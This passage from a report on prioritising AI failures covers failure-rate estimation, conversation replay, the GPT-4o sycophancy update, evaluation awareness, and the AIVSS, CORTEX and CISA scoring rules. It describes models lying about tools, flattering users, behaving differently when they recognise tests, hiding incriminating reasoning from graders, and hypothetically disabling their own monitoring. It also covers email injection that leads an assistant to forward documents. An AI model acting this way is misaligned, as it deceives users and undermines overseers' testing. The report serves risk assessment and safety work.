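The study also found that harmless rewording can greatly change a failure rate. For one harmful question, Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 28%. A team should therefore measure the rate across many phrasings of the same request.

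Reichherzer and colleagues study a failure that could occur in everyday programming. A model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without the comparison time revealing anything about them. Occasionally it writes an ordinary equality check, which can leak the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures either before or after safety training, so the researchers couldn't tell from these samples whether the training had helped.

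The researchers measure how safety training changed the model's word probabilities, then push the model in the opposite direction until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and use it to estimate the rate in the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 graded responses, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

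Both techniques require access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model only through its developer's website would have to ask the developer for the estimates.

### Replaying real conversations

Even a precise failure rate is of little use for predicting failures in deployment if the test prompts are unlike those users send. OpenAI addresses this by testing new models on its users' past conversations, an approach it called "production evaluations" in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the full method. The team removes identifying information from a conversation with an earlier model, cuts the conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. Another model grades the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the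 forecast, which the team later checks by grading real traffic in the same way.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4 the team revised its forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 responses:

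| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast underestimated how often this happens by a factor of 21, and ranked it 19th out of 20 behaviours by frequency when it was actually eighth. The forecast did correctly identify the five most common behaviours, although it ranked invented facts fourth and they were actually first.

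Among the types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models handled badly, got 7 right. But across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming it would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The replay forecasts were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially. A team that has last year's failure rates can therefore start with those and use replay to look for failures that have become more or less common in the new model.

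Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because an agent's next step depends on what a website or file contained at the time. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. When a model compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

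Companies without their own logs can replay public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines this approach. With 100,000 conversations from a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. A company that already runs a chatbot would probably get more accurate estimates from its own logs, even if it has only a few thousand conversations, because its customers may ask for quite different things than the users in a public dataset.

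Replay still can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The medication failure, at one in ten million conversations, would have less than a 10% chance of appearing once in a million replayed conversations.

### The GPT-4o flattery update

Some failures get through testing even though they are common. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release the next day, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

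A single flattering reply usually does little harm, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had led one in 10,000 of them to make a harmful decision, 50,000 people would have done so. That rate is hypothetical, and not everyone used the model in those few days, but the example shows how a failure of moderate severity can deserve a high rank. The harm could also be serious for some users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and it celebrated their hunger.

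OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so checking more responses would not necessarily have prevented the release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. The update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably made the flattery worse. A team that estimates failure rates from user complaints would likewise undercount any failure that users enjoy.

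OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release had focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Afterwards the company added tests for flattery and said it would treat problems with a model's general behaviour as reasons to block a release.

### When a model behaves differently in tests

Every estimate so far depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in real use. It may not do so if it can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

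The ability can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but saw only modest effects on its behaviour. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's awareness made the test results much less useful.

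A small difference between how a model behaves in tests and in real use can have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and it recognises 99% of tests. In a test of 10,000 conversations, it will take only 100 to be real and will misbehave about once. The measured rate is then 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. If the model never misbehaves in the test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%, but only the 100 conversations it took to be real are informative, so the correct bound is 3%.

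*Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems, because a model may recognise most tests but not all of them. In this example, the developer would have a 63% chance of catching at least one failure. That figure holds only if the model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test. A more cautious model could behave well whenever it was in doubt, and a test would then reveal a failure only if the model was convinced that the situation was real.

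Replaying real conversations is the best available way to test a model without making the test obvious. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. In tests designed to reveal scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of runs, compared with less than 0.02% of both real and replayed conversations. This is strong evidence that replay removes the obvious clues that a conversation is a test. A more capable model might still notice subtler ones, such as an out-of-date reference or an odd response from a simulated tool.

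Realistic tests also depend on graders that can detect misbehaviour. For several of OpenAI's categories, such as presenting invented facts as true, the grader checks the model's written reasoning for evidence that the model recognised the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. A falling failure rate could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that the grader misses more failures.

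### Failures that occur only when the stakes are high

A model might behave well in everyday work and badly only when it has a great deal to gain. Its overall failure rate then has two parts:

Failure rate = how often the situation arises × chance of failure in that situation

Suppose an agent would disable its own monitoring in half the tasks where it had the opportunity, but only one task in a million provides one. The overall rate is 1 in 2 million, and a replay of a million tasks would have a 61% chance of containing no cases of this failure. If the company then gives its agents new permissions and the opportunity arises in one task in 1,000, the rate rises to 1 in 2,000, although the model hasn't changed. The past rate is misleading because the model rarely had the opportunity before.

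If the logs contain some high-stakes cases, a team can replay more of them and then weight the results by how common those cases are. For example, it might replay 10,000 tasks in which the agent had administrator rights and find 20 failures, a rate of 0.2%. If such tasks make up 0.1% of all work, they contribute two failures per million tasks of all kinds. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures, but warn that it won't be enough if a new model's abilities or tools create situations that don't appear in old conversations.

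For those situations, testers have to invent scenarios, which a model is more likely to recognise as tests. Trying them on live systems could cause the harm testers want to prevent. The chance of failure may therefore remain unknown, and if the possible harm is very large, the failure may have to be ranked by its severity.

The team can still estimate how often the situation arises, and the failure can't occur more often than that. If agents could disable their monitoring in one task in 1,000, and the company runs 50,000 tasks a day, the failure can occur in at most 50 tasks a day. Removing the agents' permission to disable monitoring in nine tenths of those tasks would lower the maximum to five, even if nobody can predict how the model would behave in the rest.

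## Combining likelihood and harm into a ranked list

Once a team has estimated likelihood and harm, it needs a rule for deciding which failures to address first. It can calculate each failure's expected loss, give each failure a composite score, or sort the failures with a decision tree. These rules need different data and can rank the same failures very differently.

### Five failures in one queue

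Suppose a company knows of five failures in its AI systems. For each one it has a severity rating from 0 to 10, the probability that the failure will cause harm in the next month, and the loss that would follow. All the figures are illustrative.

| Failure | Severity | Monthly probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email injection: a stranger's message makes an assistant forward documents | 7 | 0.30 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
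| Weights attack: works only for someone who has the model's unreleased weights | 9 | 0.001 | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Offensive jokes from a chatbot | 3 | 0.95 | $5,000 | $4,750 |
| Permission flaw that only staff can use | 9 | 0.02 | $1,500,000 | $30,000 |
| File deletion by an agent in normal use | 6 | 0.40 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

Ranking by severity puts the weights attack and the permission flaw joint first, followed by email injection, file deletion and the jokes. Ranking by expected loss moves the weights attack to last, after email injection, the permission flaw, file deletion and the jokes, in that order.

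Together the five failures have an expected cost of $116,750 a month. If the company has time for two fixes and chooses them by severity, it fixes the two failures rated 9 and removes $32,000 of that cost (27%). If it chooses by expected loss, it fixes email injection and the permission flaw and removes $90,000 (77%).

The loss in this calculation has to be the average over all the ways an incident could go. Suppose nine in ten email injections cost $20,000 and the tenth costs $1.82 million. The average is $200,000, as in the table. A team that multiplied the worst case by the 30% chance of any incident would get $546,000, about nine times the correct figure of $60,000.

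Recurring failures need a similar check. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, a 95% chance of at least one in a month means about three on average. The $5,000 for offensive jokes therefore has to cover all the incidents in the month. If each incident cost $5,000, the expected loss would be about $15,000. For frequent failures, it is simpler to multiply the expected number of incidents by the average cost of one.

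### How wrong the estimates can be

As in the bank example, the company can work out how far an estimate would have to move to change the order. The weights attack overtakes email injection when its expected loss passes $60,000:

$60,000 / $2,000,000 = 0.03

That is 30 times the current estimate, so the company would still be right to fix email injection first even if it has considerably underestimated the weights attack.

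The permission flaw's rank is much more sensitive to its estimated probability. It would rise above email injection at a probability of 0.04, only twice the estimate, and fall below file deletion at about 0.013. An extra day of investigation would therefore be better spent on the permission flaw than on the weights estimate, because making the weights estimate more precise would probably not change what the company does next. Investigators could, for example, check access logs to see how many employees have come across the permission flaw.

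### Dividing by the cost of the fix

Expected loss shows which failure is the most costly to leave alone. The best one to fix first also depends on how much work it takes:

Priority = (expected loss before the fix − expected loss after it) / cost of the fix

Suppose each fix would remove its failure completely and takes the following number of engineer-days:

| Failure | Expected monthly loss | Days to fix | Loss avoided per day of work |
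|---|---|---|---|
| Permission flaw | $30,000 | 2 | $15,000 |
| File deletion | $20,000 | 5 | $4,000 |
| Email injection | $60,000 | 20 | $3,000 |
| Offensive jokes | $4,750 | 10 | $475 |
| Weights attack | $2,000 | 60 | $33 |

Email injection drops to third because it takes 20 days to fix. However, working down this list isn't always best. A team that did so with exactly 20 days available would fix the permission flaw and file deletion, have too little time left for email injection, and fix the jokes instead. That would avoid $54,750 a month, while spending all 20 days on email injection would avoid $60,000. With 27 days, the team could fix the top three and avoid $110,000 a month.

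The formula also makes it easier to compare partial fixes. If requiring approval for outgoing attachments would take four days of work and stop 80% of the email attacks, it would avoid $48,000, or $12,000 per day. The company could make that change right after fixing the permission flaw and leave the full repair for later.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

Many organisations don't have estimates of probability or dollar loss, so they use composite scores, which combine several ratings into one number. OWASP publishes one for AI agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

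An assessor starts with the flaw's base score under version 4 of CVSS, then rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 (partial) or 1:

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | It has no tools, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases |
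| Language | It accepts only structured inputs | Natural-language prompts directly drive its actions |
| Context | It ignores its environment | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Logs fully explain its actions | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | Its memory lasts across sessions |
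| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on different roles while running |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It works within a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or write and run code |

The sum of the ten ratings determines how far the score rises from the CVSS base towards 10:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
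- AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS base is 2.1, the factor sum is 6.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, so the uplift is (10 − 2.1) × (6.5 / 10) × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding the uplift to the base gives a score of 7.1 with no mitigation, which moves the flaw from Low to High.

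### Why AIVSS is closer to severity than to risk

Most of the ten factors describe how much damage an agent could do once something has gone wrong. OWASP says they expand a flaw's "blast radius". Some, such as a natural-language interface, could also make an attack easier, but none measures how often anyone will attempt one.

Only the threat multiplier reflects evidence of attacks, and it has little effect. It differs by 0.03 between a published demonstration and real attacks, which adds at most 0.3 points. OWASP keeps the gap small because many attacks on agents are just text, which anyone can copy as soon as it appears. But Google's scan of the web showed that attackers don't always adopt published prompts, so the difference between a demonstration and real attacks can matter a great deal.

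The five-item queue shows how weak the effect is. This example uses the severity ratings as CVSS base scores and assumes that every failure is in an agent with a factor sum of 6 and no mitigation. The threat multiplier is 1, its highest value, for the three likely failures and 0.5, its lowest, for the two unlikely ones. The weights attack and the permission flaw score 9.3, email injection 8.8, file deletion 8.4 and the jokes 7.2, which is the same order as ranking by severity.

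The mitigation factor has more influence. If the company counts the secrecy of the weights as a strong safeguard, the score for the weights attack falls to 6.2 and the attack moves to last place, where expected loss also puts it. But this factor can lower a score by at most a third, even if a safeguard makes an attack a thousand times less likely. OWASP says the limit is provisional and reflects the designers' consensus. It plans to adjust the limit as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

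AIVSS can also count the same feature twice. OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach through its tools when they set the CVSS base score. The tools factor then raises the score again. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, a connection to internal development systems contributes to both the base score and the tools factor.

A low-severity flaw can score high for a related reason. If the goal-shifting flaw had a CVSS base of 0, meaning no impact, it would still score 6.3 in the same assistant. OWASP argues that in such cases the agent's design is the main source of risk, so the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. This is often good advice, because restrictions also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. AIVSS is therefore a reasonable way to decide which agents have too much power, but a poor way to predict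 which of an agent's flaws attackers will use.

### CORTEX and incident counts

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, include likelihood more directly. They sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of failures. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, depending on how its number of incidents ranks against the others, and an impact from 1 to 5. They divide the product of the two by its maximum, 25, and convert it into a value between 0 and 1:

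U = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact / 25)

This value makes up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the deployment: its social sensitivity (15%), regulatory tier (15%), technical exposure (10%), public reach (10%) and remaining risk after safeguards (15%).

In CORTEX's worked example, a general-purpose chatbot, those five ratings are the same for all 29 groups and add 0.438 to every score. The order therefore depends only on likelihood times impact, but the five ratings squeeze the scores into a narrow range. Two groups with a likelihood of 0 still score 0.438, and the top group, discriminatory outcomes, scores 0.770. In CORTEX, scores of 0.85 or more are Critical and scores below 0.30 are Minimal, so no failure of this chatbot is in either tier.

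The deployment ratings matter more when a company compares different systems. With the default ratings for a medical diagnostic assistant, a failure that CORTEX rates as having no likelihood (0) scores 0.56. It ranks above a chatbot failure rated as possible (1) with an impact of 3, which scores 0.54.

Muhammad and colleagues chose the curved formula to give extra weight to the most serious combinations, but it has the opposite effect. Raising likelihood times impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04, so the worst failures get nearly identical scores.

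The likelihood ratings are also relative. If every type of incident became ten times as common, the ranks and ratings would stay the same. Feedback loop abuse, for example, has a likelihood of 0 despite three recorded incidents. The counts come from incidents reported anywhere in the world, so they can't show how often a failure will occur in one company's system. They may help a team with no records of its own choose which types of failure to test for.

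CORTEX simulates uncertainty by varying likelihood and impact by only 10% in either direction, but forecasts of rare model behaviour can be wrong by a factor of ten. The small spread in the simulated scores, a standard deviation of about 0.01, therefore makes the results look much more certain than they are.

### Arithmetic on ratings

AIVSS and CORTEX both do arithmetic on ordinal ratings, which show that one thing is greater than another but not by how much. Adding or multiplying such ratings can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

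AIVSS gives a partial rating half a point, although nothing shows that a partial factor is half as bad as a full one. Suppose two flaws both have a CVSS base score of 5, one in an agent with six partial factors and the other in an agent with two full ones. With the usual threat multiplier of 0.97, they score 6.5 and 6.0. If OWASP had set a partial rating at 0.3 points, they would score 5.9 and 6.0, and the order would reverse without any change in the agents or the assessor's judgements.

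OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal. It advises users not to average them and to treat all scores within a severity band as equivalent. These two flaws would then rank equally, since both are Medium. But seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are Critical and the other three are High, so the bands do little to rank them.

Multiplication causes a bigger problem in the five-by-five grids that many companies use for risk. Suppose likelihood gets 1 below 5%, 2 from 5%, 3 from 20%, 4 from 40% and 5 from 70%. Loss gets 1 below $10,000, and one more point at $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. The queue then looks like this:

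| Failure | Likelihood × loss | Grid score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email injection | 3 × 3 | 9 | $60,000 |
| File deletion | 4 × 2 | 8 | $20,000 |
| Offensive jokes | 5 × 1 | 5 | $4,750 |
| Permission flaw | 1 × 4 | 4 | $30,000 |
| Weights attack | 1 × 4 | 4 | $2,000 |

The permission flaw ranks below the jokes, although its expected loss is six times as high. Its expected loss is also fifteen times that of the weights attack, but the two tie because the lowest likelihood band covers both 2% and 0.1%.

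A team that wants to keep simple ratings can avoid most of this by adding points that each represent the same multiple. For example, one point could stand for roughly a threefold increase. A likelihood of 0.1% would get 0 points, with one more point at each of 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. A loss of $1,000 would get 0 points, with one more at each of $3,000, $10,000, $30,000 and so on. The team rounds each estimate to the proportionally closest step. Adding likelihood and loss points then gives email injection 5 + 5 = 10, the permission flaw 3 + 6 = 9, file deletion 5 + 3 = 8, the jokes 6 + 1 = 7 and the weights attack 0 + 7 = 7. These totals give the same order as expected loss, except for a tie at the bottom. Addition works here for the same reason it can work in Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

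### CISA's four questions

A decision tree does no arithmetic. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the June directive for US civilian agencies, sets the deadline for fixing a software flaw by four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents the same rule as a form of SSVC and defines the answers:

- **Exposure:** Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
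- **KEV status:** Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities?
- **Automation:** Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or see all the information on the system? Anything less counts as partial.

The answers lead to these deadlines:

| Exposed? | Automatable? | Not in KEV, partial | Not in KEV, total | In KEV, partial | In KEV, total |
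|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

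Evidence of exploitation has the most consistent effect. Adding a flaw to the KEV catalogue shortens the deadline, or adds the investigation, in all eight combinations of the other three answers. Changing the impact from partial to total does so in five of eight. Under this rule, a flaw that is not exposed, automatable or in the catalogue can wait for the next upgrade, even if it would give an attacker total control.

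Removing a system from the internet can also change the deadline, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. For an automatable flaw that gives total control but isn't in the catalogue, this would extend the deadline from 3 days to 60.

The directive revokes two earlier ones, ExecutiveGov reports. BOD 19-02 covered flaws in systems reachable from the internet, and BOD 22-01 created the KEV catalogue in 2021. Agencies had 14 days to fix a catalogued flaw under BOD 22-01, or six months if its CVE dated from before 2021, according to Tenable. The deadline didn't depend on where the flaw was or what an attacker could do with it, and agencies couldn't put off fixing a catalogued flaw until an upgrade. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making its own vulnerability rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match the new directive.

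### How well trees work

A common objection to SSVC is that people have to answer its questions by hand for every flaw. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) argue in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* that this makes it hard to use for thousands of flaws. CISA has removed much of this work for software by publishing the answers on KEV status, automation and impact for every CVE, so an agency only has to determine whether its own system is exposed.

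Shimizu and Hashimoto propose a decision tree that needs no manual answers. A flaw passes the first stage if it is in the KEV catalogue or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%. It becomes urgent if it also has a CVSS score of 7 or more. They tested the tree on 28,377 flaws published over 13 months, using security companies' reports of which ones attackers had exploited. It covered 85.6% of the exploited flaws and cut the number of urgent fixes by about 95%. Its efficiency was up to 18 times that of ranking by CVSS.

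Nobody appears to have run a similar test on a tree for AI failures. OWASP is developing an SSVC version of its agent score, and CERT/CC's *AIVSS* contains an unfinished draft. The draft combines the evidence of exploitation, the agent's level of autonomy and the importance of the systems the agent can affect to assign one of four priorities, from "defer" to "immediate". Six of the nine combinations of autonomy and importance are "immediate" if there is evidence of real attacks, but only one is without it, even if a demonstration is public. The draft therefore gives exploitation far more weight than the AIVSS formula does.

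### Adapting the questions to AI failures

CISA's directive covers software flaws with a CVE, so most AI failures fall outside it. The following version of the four questions is an adaptation for this purpose, which CISA has neither published nor endorsed:

| CISA's question | If there is an attacker | If there is no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Can outsiders type to the system or put content where it will read it? | Do ordinary tasks trigger the failure? |
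| KEV status | Is there reliable evidence that someone has used it, or tried to, against a real system? | Has it happened in real use? |
| Automation | Can someone repeat it many times without skilled work each time? | Can it recur without a person noticing and stopping it? |
| Technical impact | Does the attacker gain control of everything the system can read and do? | Can the system misuse all of its access, or only a small part? |

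CISA's definition of partial impact includes flaws that give an attacker only a low, random chance of total control. That definition would understate the impact of many AI failures, because attackers can often retry a prompt that rarely works. The team should judge impact over a realistic number of attempts.

Suppose the company has already seen the email injection, the jokes and the file deletion in real use. Its answers, and the deadlines they would have under CISA's table, might be:

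| Failure | Exposed | Has happened | Repeatable | Impact | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Offensive jokes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| File deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Permission flaw | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Weights attack | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |

The tree correctly puts the weights attack last and email injection in the top group, without estimates of probability or loss. But it gives the jokes the same deadline as email injection, because "partial" covers both a $5,000 problem and a $200,000 one. An AI team should add a third level, "minor", for failures that can wait for the next scheduled update no matter how often they occur.

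The permission flaw has the second-highest expected loss but gets 60 days because CISA's exposure question concerns outsiders. A company with thousands of employees or contractors might count them as untrusted, which would change that one answer to "yes" and shorten the deadline to 3 days. The team should decide who counts as untrusted before it starts sorting failures, or people may choose the answer that gives them the deadline they want.

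The deadlines also need adjusting. CISA's deadlines are for installing a patch that usually already exists, while retraining a model can take months. An AI team could use the three days to reduce the risk, for example by removing the agent's permission to delete files, and set a separate date for the full repair.

### Choosing a rule

Expected loss is the best choice for an organisation that can estimate how often its failures occur and what they cost. A bank with fraud records could use it, and so could an AI provider that replays past conversations to measure failure rates. It also suits failures that don't involve an attacker, because a team can often count those incidents directly. The estimates can be rough. In the example queue, expected losses range from $2,000 to $60,000, so an error of about 30% in any one estimate would leave most of the order unchanged.

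A start-up with three engineers and no attack records would do better with a decision tree, because its staff can find out in an afternoon whether outsiders can reach an agent and whether anyone has already misused it. A tree also suits a regulator or an organisation with many teams, because different people can apply it the same way and an auditor can check each answer.

AIVSS is more useful to a company that runs hundreds of agents and wants to know which ones to restrict. The company can compare the agents' factor sums and cut permissions for those with the highest, without treating the final score as a forecast of attacks. CORTEX's incident counts could help a team with no incident history write its first list of failures to test for.

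Organisations can also combine the rules. The company with five failures could use the adapted tree on the day a report arrives, then estimate expected loss for everything in the top group. That would rank email injection above file deletion and the jokes, although the tree puts all three in the same group. The company could also estimate expected loss for any failure with total impact, whatever its deadline, which would catch the permission flaw. The possible harm from a few failures may be so extreme that neither a low probability nor a distant deadline should decide their rank.

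## When severity should outweigh likelihood

Ranking by likelihood works badly when the likelihood is little more than a guess, when the harm is irreversible, or when a failure becomes easy to exploit before the team next reviews its list. Attackers might also switch to failures the team has decided not to fix. A team can deal with most of these problems without going back to ranking by severity alone.

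### When the probability is itself uncertain

Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that a failure's monthly probability of exploitation is 0.001, and a 10% chance that the team has missed something and the true figure is 0.2. The average is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

The average is about 21 times the likelier value, so a team that uses the likelier value to calculate expected loss will greatly understate the risk. For the weights attack in the five-failure queue, using the average would raise the expected loss from $2,000 to about $42,000 and move the attack from last place to second.

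Uncertainty matters most for failures that look unlikely, because their true probability could be many times the estimate. A failure rated at 30% can be at most 3.3 times as likely as the team thinks, while one rated at 0.1% could be 1,000 times as likely. Even if the error could go either way, the average probability is higher than the estimate. For example, if an estimate of 0.1% is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the true probability is either 0.01% or 1%, and the average is about 0.5%, five times the estimate.

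This is a good argument for using the average instead of the best guess, but it doesn't justify ignoring likelihood. In the first example, 96% of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the team has missed something. Checking for that is probably a better use of the next day than starting a 60-day repair.

The calculation is less helpful when the team can't say how likely the result is to be badly wrong. If the 10% were 1%, the weights attack would have an expected loss of about $6,000 and rank fourth. Its rank therefore depends on a number the team can't measure, so severity is a reasonable fallback.

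### Why safety frameworks start from capability

A 50% chance of losing $100,000 and a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, $50,000. Many companies could survive the first loss several times, but the second would bankrupt most of them. If the harm falls on the public, the company may not be able to compensate for it at all.

For harms of this size, leading AI developers instead use frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage severe risks and mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains this choice as a compromise between measuring risk and measuring the computing power used in training. A threshold based on risk would measure the right thing, but developers can't estimate future risks reliably enough to apply it. Computing power is easy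 to measure but is a poor guide to danger.

Under most frameworks, developers assess whether a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and whether it could complete an attack by itself. They can test for both before release, when there is no misuse to count. If they waited for misuse, the first incident might be catastrophic, and they would have no time to build safeguards.

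OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and during development if the capability is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent.

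OpenAI had not shown that Astra was Critical, and its announcement gave no probability of misuse. OpenAI acted on the highest level it couldn't rule out. This makes sense when the company can lift the restrictions after more testing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) covers misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. One of its thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, where sabotage by these systems could plausibly and irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Past frequency is a poor guide to the risk of sabotage if it happens only when the stakes are high. The policy recommends that developers argue strongly that their systems won't do this. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model can't do. Developers need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.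 These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if its competitors don't.

Likelihood still matters in both frameworks. After a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. In Anthropic's recommendations for misuse, the test is whether people would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Capability determines which risks get this scrutiny. A team ranking failures can similarly use severity to decide which ones need a detailed likelihood estimate.

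Severity should outweigh likelihood only when the severe outcome is plausible. OpenAI tracks a risk under its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Without a plausibility test, a team could invent a catastrophic outcome for almost any jailbreak, and almost every failure would rank at the top.

### Weights that nobody can recall

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that framework, argues that misuse of biology, chemistry and hacking abilities is a relatively low-stakes problem for hosted models. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, and people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened. This argument is fair for many failures, but it depends on good monitoring and on the first incident being small.

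If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't delete the copies people already have or add a new classifier to them. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned about openly released models that developers had trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Such training can transfer the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and no provider can stop people who download the result from misusing it.

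A fix issued after release helps only if whoever runs the vulnerable copy installs it. If an open-weight model follows instructions hidden in emails, the companies that use it in their assistants can protect themselves by installing a better version. If a jailbreak makes the same model help with a weapon, the attacker runs the vulnerable copy and has no reason to update it. When a developer is about to release weights, severity should therefore count for more in misuse failures than in injection failures.

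The period for estimating likelihood also changes. Suppose a jailbreak has a 0.2% chance each month of contributing to a serious attack. If the developer of a hosted model fixes it after a month, the total risk is 0.2%. If the weights are public and the monthly risk stays the same for five years, the total is:

1 − 0.998⁶⁰ = 11%

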